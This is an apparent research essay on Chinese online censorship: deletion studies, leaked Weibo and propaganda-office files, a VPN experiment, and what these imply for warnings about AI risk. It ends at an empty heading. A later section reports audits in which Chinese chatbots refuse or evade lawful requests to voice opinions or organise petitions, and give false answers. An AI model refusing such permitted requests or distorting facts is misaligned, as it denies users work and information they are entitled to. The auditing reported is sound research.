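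King and colleagues found that censors were much more likely to remove the salt rumour from local websites than from national ones. This makes sense if officials worried about crowds, because readers of a local site live near each other and can all turn up at the same shop. Officials may also have wanted to remove the rumour because it was false and made people waste their money, but that would have given them at least as much reason to remove it from national sites, where more people could read it.

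Suppose a rumour spreads in one city that an AI system has broken into a local bank and is emptying accounts, and people queue at its branches to withdraw their savings. By analogy with the salt rush, censors would remove most posts about the rumour, especially from local forums and neighbourhood pages, and might also remove posts telling people to stay calm. The theory would still predict removal if the rumour turned out to be true, because just as many people would be queuing.

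Some events that involve crowds are only lightly censored. Protests about ethnic stereotypes in the animated film *Kung Fu Panda 2* met the definition of collective action potential, but their censorship magnitude was among the lowest in that class. The researchers attribute this to the protests having little chance of growing. A small boycott of an irritating AI product might also be only lightly censored.

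### Criticism that officials asked for

The low deletion rate for criticism of policy may have another explanation. Chinese officials sometimes invite public comment on a policy, and censors have little reason to delete the responses. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) re-examined the 2013 finding in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*. They argue that the state may tolerate online criticism that it has solicited on a particular subject during an official consultation period, but not unsolicited criticism.

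An average deletion rate can hide this difference. Suppose that half of all critical posts answer an official request for comments. If censors delete 2 percent of those posts and 18 percent of the rest, they delete 10 percent overall, which is about the rate that King and colleagues found for policy topics. But they are nine times as likely to delete an uninvited post as an invited one.

Some of the surviving posts are hard to explain in this way. Officials probably didn't invite the blogger to bring up Tiananmen, and King and colleagues say they have thousands of similarly negative posts. But the surviving posts don't show how many uninvited critics had their posts deleted. The objection therefore weakens the claim that criticism carries no extra risk, even if it cannot explain all of the tolerance.

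If the CAC published a draft rule on AI and asked for comments, objecting to the draft would be safer during the comment period than a month after it closed. Researchers who collected posts only during that period would overestimate how freely people can criticize AI policy.

### Names, dates and other specifics

Anyone with a browser could open the sites in the 2011 study. WeChat's public accounts, where organisations and individuals publish articles for their followers, are harder to study because search engines do not index the articles. In 2017, a team at the University of Hong Kong built a system to collect them. According to Global Voices' *Censored on WeChat* (2019), the system tracked more than 4,000 accounts that covered daily news, rechecked their articles periodically, and saved a copy of any that disappeared.

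*A Systematic Analysis of Social Media Censorship in China* (Fu, 2021) summarizes a 2020 study of WeChat by Fu and Tai. They matched each of 2,280 deleted articles with a surviving article, controlling for the account and the topic, and looked for words that distinguished the two groups. One measure, relative risk, compares how often a term occurs in each group. For example, if a company's name appeared in 60 deleted articles and 20 surviving ones, its relative risk would be 3.

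Articles with more "focal terms" were more likely to disappear. Focal terms are specific details that readers may come to associate with a controversy, such as the name of a company in a trade dispute, the date of an event, or the name of a celebrity or university in a #MeToo case. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two strangers who have to meet in New York without arranging a place might both go to Grand Central Station, because each expects the other to think of it. Similarly, a name or a date can help angry readers coordinate even if they have never spoken to one another. Tai and Fu therefore think that neither criticism nor calls for action fully account for what censors remove. Even an article supporting the government can disappear. Fu's example is one whose title sarcastically thanked Donald Trump.

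The researchers matched articles by account and topic, so they can show what makes one article more likely to be censored than a similar one, but not which accounts or topics censors treat most harshly.

For AI warnings, this would mean that an article's details affect its risk of deletion more than its subject does. Suppose the same account posts two articles arguing that companies are building AI they can't control, one in general terms and the other naming a Chinese company, the engineer who resigned from it and the date of the accident that followed. The specific article is more useful to readers and, on this evidence, more likely to be deleted. The word "superintelligence" would add little risk to either article unless it had become associated with a particular controversy.

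### Who is writing

Mary Gallagher and Blake Miller's finding about which users platforms report to the authorities comes from a leaked collection of 8,427 internal Weibo logs. Managers wrote the logs to tell staff how to handle particular content. The researchers analysed the logs from 2012, recording each one's subject and any instructions about types of user, numbers of reposts or tone. They then tested which of these were associated with an order to report someone.

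The user's influence was the strongest predictor of whether managers ordered staff to report a post. Extreme language, large numbers of reposts and content that "incites" also made an order to report more likely, but even collective action as a subject had no statistically significant effect. When a rumour spread that the television host Yang Lan had become a US citizen, managers told staff to delete posts by users with little influence and report those by influential users.

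Reporting a user is different from deleting a post, so these results do not directly contradict King and colleagues, but one of the logs does. During a taxi strike in Hangzhou in August 2012, managers allowed news of the strike to circulate. They told staff to hide only posts that incited people or appealed to other cities, and to report the original poster. If censors always removed everything about a collective action event, they would have removed the news too. In a strike against driverless taxis, censors might likewise leave up "Drivers in Wuhan have stopped work" but hide "Drivers in Changsha should join them."

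Essays are censored under somewhat different rules. *Censoring the Intellectual Public Space in China* (Yan and Li, 2023) analysed the leaked database of a leading website that republishes essays and commentary by Chinese intellectuals. The database contained 144,280 articles from 2000 to 2020, including 5,406 that the site had hidden from the public on the orders of state regulators. Because regulators ordered these removals, they are better evidence of what the state wants than deletions on a commercial platform, where a nervous company may have acted on its own.

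Yan and Li found two kinds of censorship. In what they call thematic censorship, regulators remove individual articles that contradict basic national policies, the official version of history or the values the state promotes. In persona censorship, they remove everything by a particular author. The main predictor of a complete ban was a record of insulting the Party's supreme leaders. An author's influence had little or no effect on the likelihood of a ban, and articles with more specific terms were no more likely to disappear.

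These results conflict with the findings from WeChat and Weibo. Yan and Li think this is because social media posts are short, often anonymous, and mostly about immediate concerns, while essayists write at length under their own names about where the country should go. An insult to a leader is a more serious act of defiance when a well-known scholar signs it. Their findings also fit Shao's distinction between complaints about results and challenges to the Party. But the site mainly reprinted work that had already appeared elsewhere, so the articles had probably passed at least one round of censorship before entering the database.

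An essay about superintelligence is more like the articles on this site than like a Weibo post about a strike. If regulators treat it like those articles, a general argument that machines may escape human control should stay online, since it doesn't contradict official history or insult anyone. An essay would be at greater risk if its author argued that China should stop developing advanced AI, because that would oppose a policy the state promotes. And if the author had once mocked Xi Jinping in print, even a cautious essay on AI safety could be removed along with the rest of that author's work.

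### Protest posts that stayed online

Other researchers have counted the posts that remain online. Qin, Stromberg and Wu, in *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*, analysed 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013, which a company had downloaded. They found 5.3 million posts about corruption, more than 2.5 million about protests, and 382,000 about more violent conflicts, such as riots. They considered this last category the most sensitive, and words such as "suppression" and "tear-gas bomb" were unusually common in it.

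This count of surviving posts doesn't refute the claim that censors remove talk of collective action, because it doesn't show what share of posts they deleted. If users had written 12.5 million posts about protests and censors had deleted 80 percent of them, 2.5 million would still have survived.

Some of the posts may also have been deleted after the company copied them. The company downloaded posts by the most popular users at least once a day and posts by the least popular once a week. Earlier research cited by Qin and colleagues found that about 30 percent of deletions on Weibo happen within half an hour and 90 percent within 24 hours. A popular user's post could therefore still be deleted after it was copied, while an unknown user's post that was already a week old probably would not be.

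The count does show that censorship of protest talk was far from complete. The authorities may have had a reason to leave some of it up. Qin and colleagues could use Weibo posts to predict protests and strikes one day ahead and corruption charges against officials a year ahead, and a government could do the same. Leaving the posts up also had a drawback, since strikes and protests became more common in places where more people used Weibo.

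Officials who want to know where drivers or office workers are angry about AI face the same trade-off. They may leave complaints up while these help them identify trouble, then delete them when a gathering looks likely. Even if one complaint has stayed up for three weeks, the next may be deleted.

### Deletions with no obvious political reason

Much of what censors delete doesn't seem threatening, though in all of these theories they are protecting the regime from a threat. Ng (2015) tracked more than 36,000 posts on WeChat's public accounts for *Politics, Rumors, and Ambiguity*, a report for the Canadian research group Citizen Lab. The deleted posts included ones about policy, news, corruption and rumours. Yang (2024) studied about 28 million censored posts in *Essays on Censorship and Public Opinion in Authoritarian Regimes* and found that censors also remove a substantial amount of non-political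 content. According to *Censoring the Small Stuff*, a summary of the version that Yang published in 2025, most of the censored articles were unrelated to politically threatening topics.

Political posts can be much more likely to be deleted than other posts even when most deleted posts are non-political. Most of what people write is not political, so even a low deletion rate for ordinary posts produces many deletions. Suppose users write 10,000 political posts, of which censors delete half, and 990,000 other posts, of which they delete 1 percent. The censors delete 5,000 political posts and 9,900 others. About two-thirds of the deleted posts are non-political, although a political post is 50 times as likely to be deleted.

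In two survey experiments in China, Yang showed some people examples of censored political content only, and others a mixture of censored political and non-political content. Those who saw the mixture expressed more support for censorship and for the regime. Yang argues that this is because people come to see censorship as a normal part of running the internet. If so, readers who notice that an article on AI risk has disappeared may not assume that the government is hiding something.

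In another part of the dissertation, Yang examined Chinese social media articles about liberal democracies from 2018 to 2022. The censors mainly tried to keep readers from learning how democratic institutions work, rather than to make Western countries look bad. They could therefore object to a detailed account of how voters and legislators abroad forced an AI company to change its plans. They would not have this reason to censor a report that an American scientist fears superintelligence, because it teaches readers nothing about democracy.

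There is very little direct evidence about AI. China Digital Times, a site that archives censored Chinese writing, chose ten deleted articles and essays to represent 2023, and one of them was about ChatGPT. So an article about AI can be deleted, but one case can't show how often this happens or whether the AI content was the reason.

A better test would follow posts containing terms such as "superintelligence" and "loss of control" for several months. It would compare large accounts with small ones, general arguments with posts that name a company, and quiet weeks with weeks when people gathered. If the event and the author matter as much as existing studies suggest, deletion rates should differ much more in those comparisons than between posts that use the word "superintelligence" and similar posts that don't.

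### Posts missing from the data

Even that test would miss posts that a filter blocked before publication, because researchers can't download them. Filters also change with the political calendar. Researchers who sent test messages through WeChat around the Communist Party's national congress in October 2017 found 531 keyword combinations that the app blocked because of the congress. About a year later, roughly three-quarters of those combinations went through. An AI warning that named a national leader might therefore be blocked during a congress but go through the next autumn.

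Most deletion studies also cover only public posts. According to *Censorship in the Semi-private Domain* (2021), censors in semi-private channels are equally hostile to criticism of the government and calls for collective action, whereas in public they are more likely to ignore criticism. Moving an argument about AI policy from a public page to a more private channel for safety could therefore be a mistake.

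When people censor themselves by not writing a post, researchers have to ask them about it. For *How We Express Ourselves Freely*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2022) surveyed 526 Weibo users about censorship, self-censorship and ways of evading the controls. Respondents may not want to admit what they have held back, or may no longer notice that they are holding back.

These gaps can make censorship look much milder than it is. Suppose 100 people want to attack the government's AI policy. Sixty decide not to risk it, a filter blocks another 20, and the remaining 20 publish. Censors delete two of those posts the next day. A researcher who tracks deletions will report that censors removed 10 percent of the criticism, although 82 of the 100 critics were silenced. King and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe self-censorship or the effects of threats and violence. They suspect that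 the discussions they missed, though fewer, are the ones that matter most to the government.

For abstract warnings about superintelligence, the most important gap in these studies may be that they don't measure visibility. A researcher who finds a post still at its address will count it as surviving, even if the platform has removed it from search results and recommendations. If Roberts is right, the authorities would most likely limit such a warning this way. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the post's readership with that of similar posts on harmless subjects, or search for the post from many ordinary accounts and record how often it appears.

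## Experiments with posts and with readers

Researchers who track deletions can't control who writes the posts or what they say. People who attack the government may also write more angrily than its supporters, or have more followers, and either difference could be why censors delete their posts. In an experiment, researchers write the posts themselves and assign them to accounts at random, so such differences even out. They also know about every post they submitted, including those that never appeared.

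King and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2013 and published it in 2014. In later experiments, researchers gave students in Beijing free access to foreign sites and asked chatbots political questions.

### 1,200 posts on 100 sites

King and colleagues chose 97 of China's top blogging sites and its three leading microblogs, including Weibo. Private firms ran 55 of the 100 sites, state-owned enterprises 25 and the government 20. In each of three rounds between April and July 2013, the researchers submitted two posts from each of two accounts on every site, for a total of 1,200 posts.

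Native speakers wrote every post by hand. They modelled the posts on real ones, including some that censors had removed, and kept each to 100–200 characters. Half the posts were about government actions that people were discussing online but not protesting, such as a rental tax and fines for driving through yellow lights. Another 400 were about four events with collective action potential, and the last 200 were about two borderline cases.

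Each account published one post about a policy and one about a collective action event or a borderline case. The researchers randomly chose the order of the posts, the events they covered, and whether the account supported the government in the first post and criticized it in the second, or the reverse. The same assistants wrote all the types of post and used the same keywords in each. If censors removed more posts of one type, the researchers could attribute the difference to the posts' topic or stance rather than to who wrote them.

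Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Taking the government's side made no clear difference. Its estimated effect was positive for six of the 12 events and policies and negative for the other six, and only one estimate was clearly different from zero.

This experiment is better evidence against state critique theory than the researchers' 2013 tracking study, which had found the same pattern. But it rests on only four collective action events, and Shao's objection that three of them also challenged the Party still applies. None of the policies concerned technology. The accounts were also new and presumably had few followers, so the experiment can't show how censors treat a famous critic. If the result carries over to AI, an unknown user who called a national AI plan reckless would be no more likely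 to be censored than one who praised it.

### Filters that catch praise

Sixty-six of the 100 sites used automated review on at least some posts, meaning that software held a post back until a censor had read it. These sites held 40 percent of all submissions, and 63 percent of the held posts never appeared. Automated review therefore kept about a quarter of all posts, or roughly 300 of the 1,200, from being published. A researcher who tracked only published posts would have missed these unpublished posts.

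The software was bad at finding what the censors wanted to remove. It held posts about collective action events only slightly more often than other posts. Almost all of the 20-to-40-point difference arose later, when human censors read the posts.

If anything, the software held posts that supported the government slightly more often than posts that criticized it. One reason was that people who praised the new anti-corruption policy used the word "corruption" more often than people who attacked it. A filter that looked for "AI" next to "unemployment" would likewise hold both "The government's retraining scheme will prevent AI unemployment" and "The government has no answer to AI unemployment." This finding probably applies less well today than the others, because large platforms now use language models that can take context into account.

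To see how the software worked, the researchers also set up their own discussion forum in China, which only the team could use. They rented a server and installed one of the country's most popular forum programs. Automated review was off when they installed it, but the forum's owner could turn it on for particular keywords, users, internet addresses or sections of the forum, or for certain hours of the day.

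The software company's support staff readily explained how to censor the forum to the government's satisfaction. They recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this, King and colleagues estimated that Chinese internet companies employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors. The researchers also found a keyword list that a software provider offered its clients. It included every keyword they had worked out from their own held posts, except those about events after the list's date.

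Government-run sites held the largest share of posts for review, and private sites the smallest. King and colleagues explain that a government employee who lets a dangerous post through can lose the job immediately, while the operator of a private site wants as many posts as possible to attract users. By this reasoning, a city government's forum would be more likely than a commercial one to delay a complaint about driverless taxis.

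### Protests elsewhere

King and colleagues found no clear effect on censorship in the two borderline cases, the Hong Kong march and the online photo campaign against child abuse. The marchers, on 1 July 2013, demanded democracy and the resignation of the city's chief executive. The police counted 30,000 people and the organisers 430,000. The photo campaign began when Ye Haiyan, a women's rights advocate, stood outside a primary school with a sign after its principal had taken six girls to a hotel.

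News of foreign protests against AI should be even safer. Thirty protesters outside an AI company in San Francisco are farther away and far fewer, and they demand nothing from Beijing.

This prediction is less certain partly because the experiment used only about 100 posts on each case and could have missed a modest effect. China also blocked Instagram during larger protests in Hong Kong in September 2014, a month after the study appeared, so its tolerance for news of protests outside the mainland had limits.

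The prediction also wouldn't cover a post urging Chinese readers to copy the protest. And if taxi drivers were protesting in Wuhan, a censor removing everything about them might well remove news of a similar protest in San Francisco too.

### Criticism of Xi Jinping

King and colleagues studied criticism of China's top leader by tracking posts rather than running an experiment. In December 2013, Xi Jinping queued for steamed buns at an ordinary Beijing restaurant. The visit set off a burst of posts in which people also discussed corruption, house prices and the lack of elections. The researchers collected 82,280 posts and found that censors had removed 18 percent of those that criticized Xi and 14 percent of those that supported him, a difference within the margin of error. Censors removed 21 percent of the posts that only described the visit.

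The researchers concluded that people could attack even the top leaders without fear of censorship. That is too strong, since censors removed nearly a fifth of the critical posts. They also removed posts about Xi somewhat more often than posts in three bursts that involved sensitive names but no protest. They removed 12 percent of the posts about a woman who had married a man for his view of a palace in Tibet, 10 percent of those about the very long name of a government office in Xinjiang, and 6 percent of those about artists' cats, including Ai Weiwei's. But the subjects are so different that the comparison is only rough.

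In 2013, then, a complaint about AI that blamed Xi by name would probably have had a good chance of staying online. Assuming the same today would be risky. The letter about Xi's weight and the bans on essayists who had insulted leaders suggest that censors treat mockery of top leaders as a separate offence.

### Free access that few students used

These experiments concern what people in China can post. The reach of foreign AI warnings also depends on whether people would read foreign material if they could. The economists Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this with undergraduates at two Beijing universities, one of them among the best in the country.

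In November 2015, 1,807 students completed a first survey. The researchers set aside 331 who already used a VPN or a similar tool and divided the other 1,476 at random into four groups:

- 313 students received a free VPN for 18 months.
- 650 received the VPN and four months of encouragement to read foreign news.
- 328 received the encouragement but no VPN.
- 185 received neither.

The VPN was one of the best on the market, normally cost $25 a month, and took less than a minute to set up. Despite repeated reminders, only 55 percent of the students who received it without encouragement ever activated it. The researchers had also given 100 students a free subscription to a Chinese video service, and 86 percent of them activated it within a week, so the students weren't simply ignoring the researchers' messages.

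Those who used the VPN regularly spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, mostly services such as Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. They spent almost no time on foreign news sites, and fewer than 5 percent visited them more than twice a week.

Free access alone would make little difference. At these rates, if 1,000 similar students received a free VPN, about 550 would activate it and about 400 would keep using it, but at most 20 would become regular readers of foreign news. An AI warning in a foreign newspaper would therefore reach very few of them.

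The encouragement began with two months of newsletters that introduced blocked news sites and explained that these sites often covered sensitive events differently from Chinese media. The newsletters had little effect. Over the next two months, the researchers held four quizzes and paid $2.50 for each correct answer. Students could find the answers within a couple of minutes on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Among students who had activated the VPN, reading time on that site rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week.

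The students kept reading after the payments stopped. At the end of the experiment, about 23 percent of the encouraged students with a VPN paid to renew it. Chen and Yang think that most students had underestimated the value of foreign news until they read it. They doubt that fear was the main obstacle, because such small payments probably wouldn't have overcome it. They can't rule out other explanations, such as habit.

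Although the newsletters told students where to look, most did not start reading until the researchers paid them. Yang later told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look", but that alone was not enough for most of these students. Similarly, few people might open a link to a foreign essay on loss of control over AI unless they had some other reason to.

### What reading changed

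By the end of the experiment, the students who had received both the VPN and the encouragement differed from the others in several ways:

- They answered 0.9 more questions correctly in a quiz of seven about recent, politically sensitive events.
- They were 42 percent more likely to have heard of protests in Greater China over the previous decade, such as the 2014 Hong Kong protests.
- They expected slower economic growth in China.
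- Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10.
- They were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan to apply to graduate schools abroad.

They were no more likely to report taking part in protests. If reading foreign AI warnings had a similar effect, a worried student would be more likely to choose a different career or leave the country than to organise a demonstration. That would give the authorities less reason to fear such reading, at least in the short term.

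The news also spread slowly. If a student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. If the 20 regular readers in the earlier example all learned about a foreign AI accident and each had three roommates, only about eight of the 60 roommates would know about it as a result. Chen and Yang measured conversations only among roommates, so they may have missed other ways the news spread.

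The experiment has other limits. About a quarter of the students dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates in each group. Participants were mostly from an elite university. They may have been more curious than other people in China, but they were also better informed to begin with, so the effects could be larger or smaller among other people in China.

### Why AI might attract more readers

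Students in 2015 had little practical reason to read an American newspaper's report on polluted groundwater. Many students today use AI for their work, and it may affect whether they find a job, so they may look for foreign writing about it without being paid.

Foreign chatbots give people another reason to get around the firewall. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, a few months after its launch (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). Someone who buys a VPN to use ChatGPT can also read foreign essays about AI risk. This reason has probably weakened since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched the best American ones.

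Even people who get a VPN to use AI may not read the warnings. The students with free VPNs spent over an hour a day on foreign sites and still ignored foreign news, and a person who wants help with an essay or code may do the same. But the researchers couldn't see which pages students visited on Facebook, Twitter or YouTube, where users might come across AI warnings without looking for them.

A dramatic event might not bring in many new readers either. When the Panama Papers, a huge leak about offshore wealth, became news in April 2016, the encouraged students spent 157 percent more time than usual on the *New York Times* site. But the share of students who visited it regularly changed much less. A serious AI accident abroad might likewise lead existing readers to read more without attracting many new ones.

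Chinese media cover some foreign campaigns about AI, and people can read a translated article on WeChat without a VPN. Low demand for foreign news would therefore matter mainly for warnings that Chinese media leave out.

### What Chinese chatbots refuse to answer

People can also ask a chatbot about AI risk and, if it answers, get the argument in seconds, even when a platform has made every essay on the subject hard to find. But Chinese chatbots are subject to political controls too. Rules that took effect in August 2023 prohibit them from producing content that incites subversion or undermines social stability. Companies must also pass a security assessment before they release a chatbot that could influence public opinion or mobilize people.

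Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models' refusal rates ranged from 10 percent (ChatGLM) to 60 percent (BaiChuan). DeepSeek refused about 36 percent of the questions, and no American model refused more than 3 percent.

Some of the answers were also false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. A reader who didn't know who Liu was might not realise that anything was missing.

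The most sensitive subjects were broadly those that collective action theory predicts. BaiChuan was most likely to refuse questions about democracy movements, followed by ethnic issues and protests. The models rarely refused questions about China's leaders and policies. But nearly all the questions were requests for basic facts, such as "Please tell me about Xi Jinping", so they don't show whether a model would help someone criticize Xi.

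Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested this with a design much like that of the 2013 posting experiment. They wrote 216 requests from an imaginary citizen about 18 political topics, including the minimum wage and benefits for gig workers. Some asked for help organising a lawful, peaceful event such as a petition, strike or boycott. Others asked for help researching and writing a statement of the citizen's opinion. The citizen either supported or opposed the government's policy, and lived in China, a foreign country or an invented place.

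Four Chinese models, including DeepSeek, refused 86 percent of the requests about China but only 24 percent of the same requests about foreign countries. The table shows how often they refused each type of request, averaged over the three settings.

| Request | Supports the policy | Opposes the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Help to express an opinion | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Help to organise people | 53.7% | 65.7% |

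Requests to organise people raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points on average, and opposition to the government raised it by 15. The results partly fit both theories, although collective action had the larger effect. The models refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. The 42 percent refusal rate for criticism alone covers foreign and invented governments as well, so the rate for criticism of the Chinese government was presumably higher.

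When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests, three of the four correctly labelled 95 percent of the political criticism as not mobilising anyone, so the models weren't refusing criticism because they mistook it for organising. They may refuse it because companies would rather refuse too much than risk a penalty, as platforms do when they have to guess what to delete. The experiment can't confirm this because it shows only how the models behave. American models also refused requests about China more often than the same requests about other countries, though much less often than the Chinese models did.

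The gap between requests about China and requests about foreign countries was much smaller in Chinese than in English. The models also evaded the request in 23 percent of their Chinese answers, for example by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2 percent in English. A researcher who counted only outright refusals would miss these evasions.

Other audits have found similar behaviour. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) gives an example in which Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 refused a question sensitive in China but answered a comparable one about France. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked DeepSeek in Chinese to comment on 646 politically sensitive topics. For some, it returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

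None of Pan and Xu's 145 questions or Liu and colleagues' 18 topics is about AI risk. The closest of Pan and Xu's questions are about the social credit system and the government's use of "big data" for surveillance. By analogy, a Chinese chatbot would probably explain why a superintelligence might escape human control, since the question doesn't involve the Chinese government or a gathering. It would be much less likely to help someone write an attack on China's AI policy, and least likely to help drivers organise a protest against robotaxis. But a chatbot's refusal to help write a protest notice doesn't show that a platform would delete the notice if the drivers wrote it themselves.

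### Running the experiments again

Repeating the 2013 posting experiment would be much harder today. The researchers needed 200 accounts and submitted some posts from the United States. Platforms now require a real identity, so the account holders would take a personal risk, especially if they posted about protests. The results would also be harder to interpret, because platforms have dropped many of their censorship notices and sometimes hide a post from everyone but its author.

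The conditions for Chen and Yang's experiment have also changed since it began in 2015. No Chinese law explicitly regulated VPN use then, but the researchers expected tighter rules after the Cybersecurity Law of 2016. Students who receive a free VPN now may have more reason to fear using it.

Chatbots are easier to test, because researchers can send them the same request thousands of times without involving anyone in China. Researchers could reuse Liu and colleagues' design, changing only the topic. They could ask each model for help criticizing a plan to speed up AI development, or organizing a petition against it, with one version of the request set in Wuhan and another in Boston.

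## Leaked files, censors' orders and official campaigns

Deletion studies and experiments show what happens to a post, but researchers have to infer why. With documents, they can read the instructions directly. But leaked files cover only the offices that happened to have a leak, and an instruction doesn't prove that anyone followed it.

### The e-mails of a district propaganda office

In December 2014, an anonymous blogger published two years of e-mails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. The office directed local members of the "50c party", people who post for the government while pretending to be ordinary citizens. The name comes from a rumour that they earn half a yuan, about eight US cents, for each post.

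Most journalists and scholars believed that these people argued with the government's critics. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) say in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* that they believed this too until they analysed the e-mails. Staff had sent copies of their posts to the office to claim credit for finished assignments, so the researchers could collect 43,757 posts they knew were government work. Staff at more than 200 government offices, including the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court, had written nearly all of them. The researchers found no sign that anyone was paid per post, and they guess that posting was part of the job.

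The researchers read 200 randomly chosen leaked posts. None argued with a critic or taunted a foreign country. Using software, they then estimated that about 80 percent of all the leaked posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans, thanks to revolutionary martyrs and encouragement to work hard. One post read simply "I love China". Another 14 percent praised the government or made mild suggestions without replying to anyone.

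Staff might have reported only their cheerful posts, so the researchers also downloaded 167,977 posts from Weibo accounts named in the e-mails. About 6 percent of these were argumentative. To look beyond Zhanggong, they picked 100 counties at random and found accounts with ten or fewer followers that had reacted to the county government's posts. About 8 percent of these accounts' posts were arguments or taunts.

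Posing as ordinary users, the researchers then sent the owners private messages asking whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for such work. Of those who replied, 59 percent said yes. So did 57 percent of the known government posters from Zhanggong, but only 19 percent of a random sample of other Weibo users. This suggests that most of the accounts outside Zhanggong did belong to government posters.

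The Zhanggong posts came in bursts. After deadly riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the office sent an e-mail at 5:30 p.m. highlighting three popular posts about Xinjiang. By 8 p.m. it had told the city government that it had created hundreds of posts, on subjects such as local economic development and Xi Jinping's "China Dream" slogan. The largest burst, more than 18,000 posts about heroes and martyrs, came around the spring festival for honouring the dead, which has often been an occasion for protest.

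King and colleagues conclude that the government posts to distract people from events that could lead to collective action. The Shanshan e-mails support this well, but the archive as a whole supports it less clearly. Only two of the eight largest bursts of posts followed sudden violence. Several others coincided with party meetings or official holidays, which a propaganda office would presumably celebrate anyway. Bored employees may also have posted slogans because slogans are easy to write. The researchers acknowledge that they could not measure whether the posts distracted anyone.

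If the pattern still holds, government posters, known as the 50c party, would mostly ignore an essay on loss of control. If taxi drivers surrounded a robotaxi depot, the posters would be more likely to fill local forums with tributes to war heroes than to defend driverless cars. An angry reply to an AI warning is therefore probably not from a government poster, although readers often assume it is. In a sample of posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50c party, 65 percent were arguments or taunts.

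### From 43,757 posts to 448 million

The study's best-known number, 448 million government-written posts a year, is an extrapolation from this one district. The researchers calculated it in four steps:

1. Staff wrote 30,215 of the leaked posts within a single year.
2. The researchers found 1,031 Weibo accounts in Zhanggong that seemed to exist only for government posting, and the e-mails mentioned 202 of them. They assumed that the e-mails had captured the same share of posts as of accounts. The district's total for the year is then 30,215 × 1,031 / 202, or about 154,000.
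3. This comes to 0.531 posts per internet user in the district. At the same rate, Jiangxi province would produce 10.65 million posts.
4. They divided the 10.65 million by the number of internet users in Jiangxi to get 0.7255 posts per user, and multiplied this by China's 618 million internet users.

The last two steps are inconsistent, because the third implies that Jiangxi had about 20 million internet users and the fourth uses 14.68 million. Using either number in both steps would give a national total of about 328 million. Assuming that Zhanggong is typical of China could easily introduce a larger error than this inconsistency does, so the estimate is best read as hundreds of millions.

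Slightly more than half of the posts were on government websites. By the study's figures, the other 212 million were among about 80 billion posts on commercial sites, or about one in 380. That is far too few to crowd out other posts on an ordinary day, which may be why the office concentrated them in bursts. The government's share of political discussion is larger. Qin and colleagues estimate that government-affiliated accounts, a slightly different group, wrote 4 percent of Weibo posts about politics and economics.

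### Orders that Weibo did not carry out

The Weibo logs that Gallagher and Miller studied came from a former employee of the company's censorship department. Each log contains the orders for one shift, ten hours by day or fourteen by night, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *The business of censorship* (2016). The man said he had quit because he found the work "maleficent" and had kept the logs so that people could study them. Weibo's owner, Sina, would not verify them. According to China Digital Times' *Documents Show How Weibo Filters Sensitive News*, the former employee said the logs covered most of the department's internal orders from April 2011 to late 2014.

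Miller (2018), in *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, used leaked Weibo documents to compare the government's directives with what the company did. Weibo disobeyed 16 percent of them, mainly because it worried about censoring more strictly than its competitor Tencent. This is a principal-agent problem, in which the government (the principal) delegates a task to a company (the agent) that has different interests and that it can't watch all the time. Miller also finds that divisions within the Chinese state make the problem worse.

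A researcher who tracks only deletions can't see this disobedience. If the government orders a platform to remove posts on 100 subjects and the platform complies on 84, the other 16 look like subjects the government tolerates. An AI warning may therefore stay on Weibo because the company ignored an order.

But companies disobeyed too rarely to explain why, as King and colleagues found in 2011, censors deleted only about 10 percent of posts criticizing government policies. If the government had ordered all such posts removed and companies had ignored one order in six, most of the posts would still have disappeared. The authorities must never have ordered the removal of most of this criticism.

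Companies probably disobey less often now, because the penalties are heavier. The Jamestown Foundation reports that the CAC penalized RedNote in September 2025 for "undermining the online ecosystem". Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance now sell AI products, so they might also bury complaints about those products without a government order. The Weibo logs are too old to show whether this happens.

### Orders about AI

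China Digital Times publishes leaked orders to the media and platforms in a series called "Directives from the Ministry of Truth". A brief web search found no leaked order about AI risk or AI layoffs. This is weak evidence that the authorities have issued none, because the public learns of an order only if a recipient leaks it. Platforms may also not need a special order to remove posts that general rules already let them remove.

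The government can also keep AI layoffs out of the news without involving censors. The Next Web's *China's state-run Workers' Daily calls for a 'dam' to protect labour rights* says that officials have reportedly warned employers, especially technology companies, not to cut jobs openly. A company that lets people go quietly makes no announcement for anyone to share.

The CAC runs public campaigns about AI, but they concern what people make with it. In September 2026 the regulator announced that platforms had removed more than 5.6 million items and penalized over 49,000 accounts in a campaign against AI misuse. *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, lists the examples the regulator published, which include fake disaster footage, face-swapped celebrities, violent cartoons for children and rewritten versions of classic novels. None of them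 is a warning about AI or jobs. The regulator chose the examples to educate the public, so they may not be typical of the 5.6 million items, but they give no sign that it regards AI warnings as a problem in their own right.

### The campaign against pessimism

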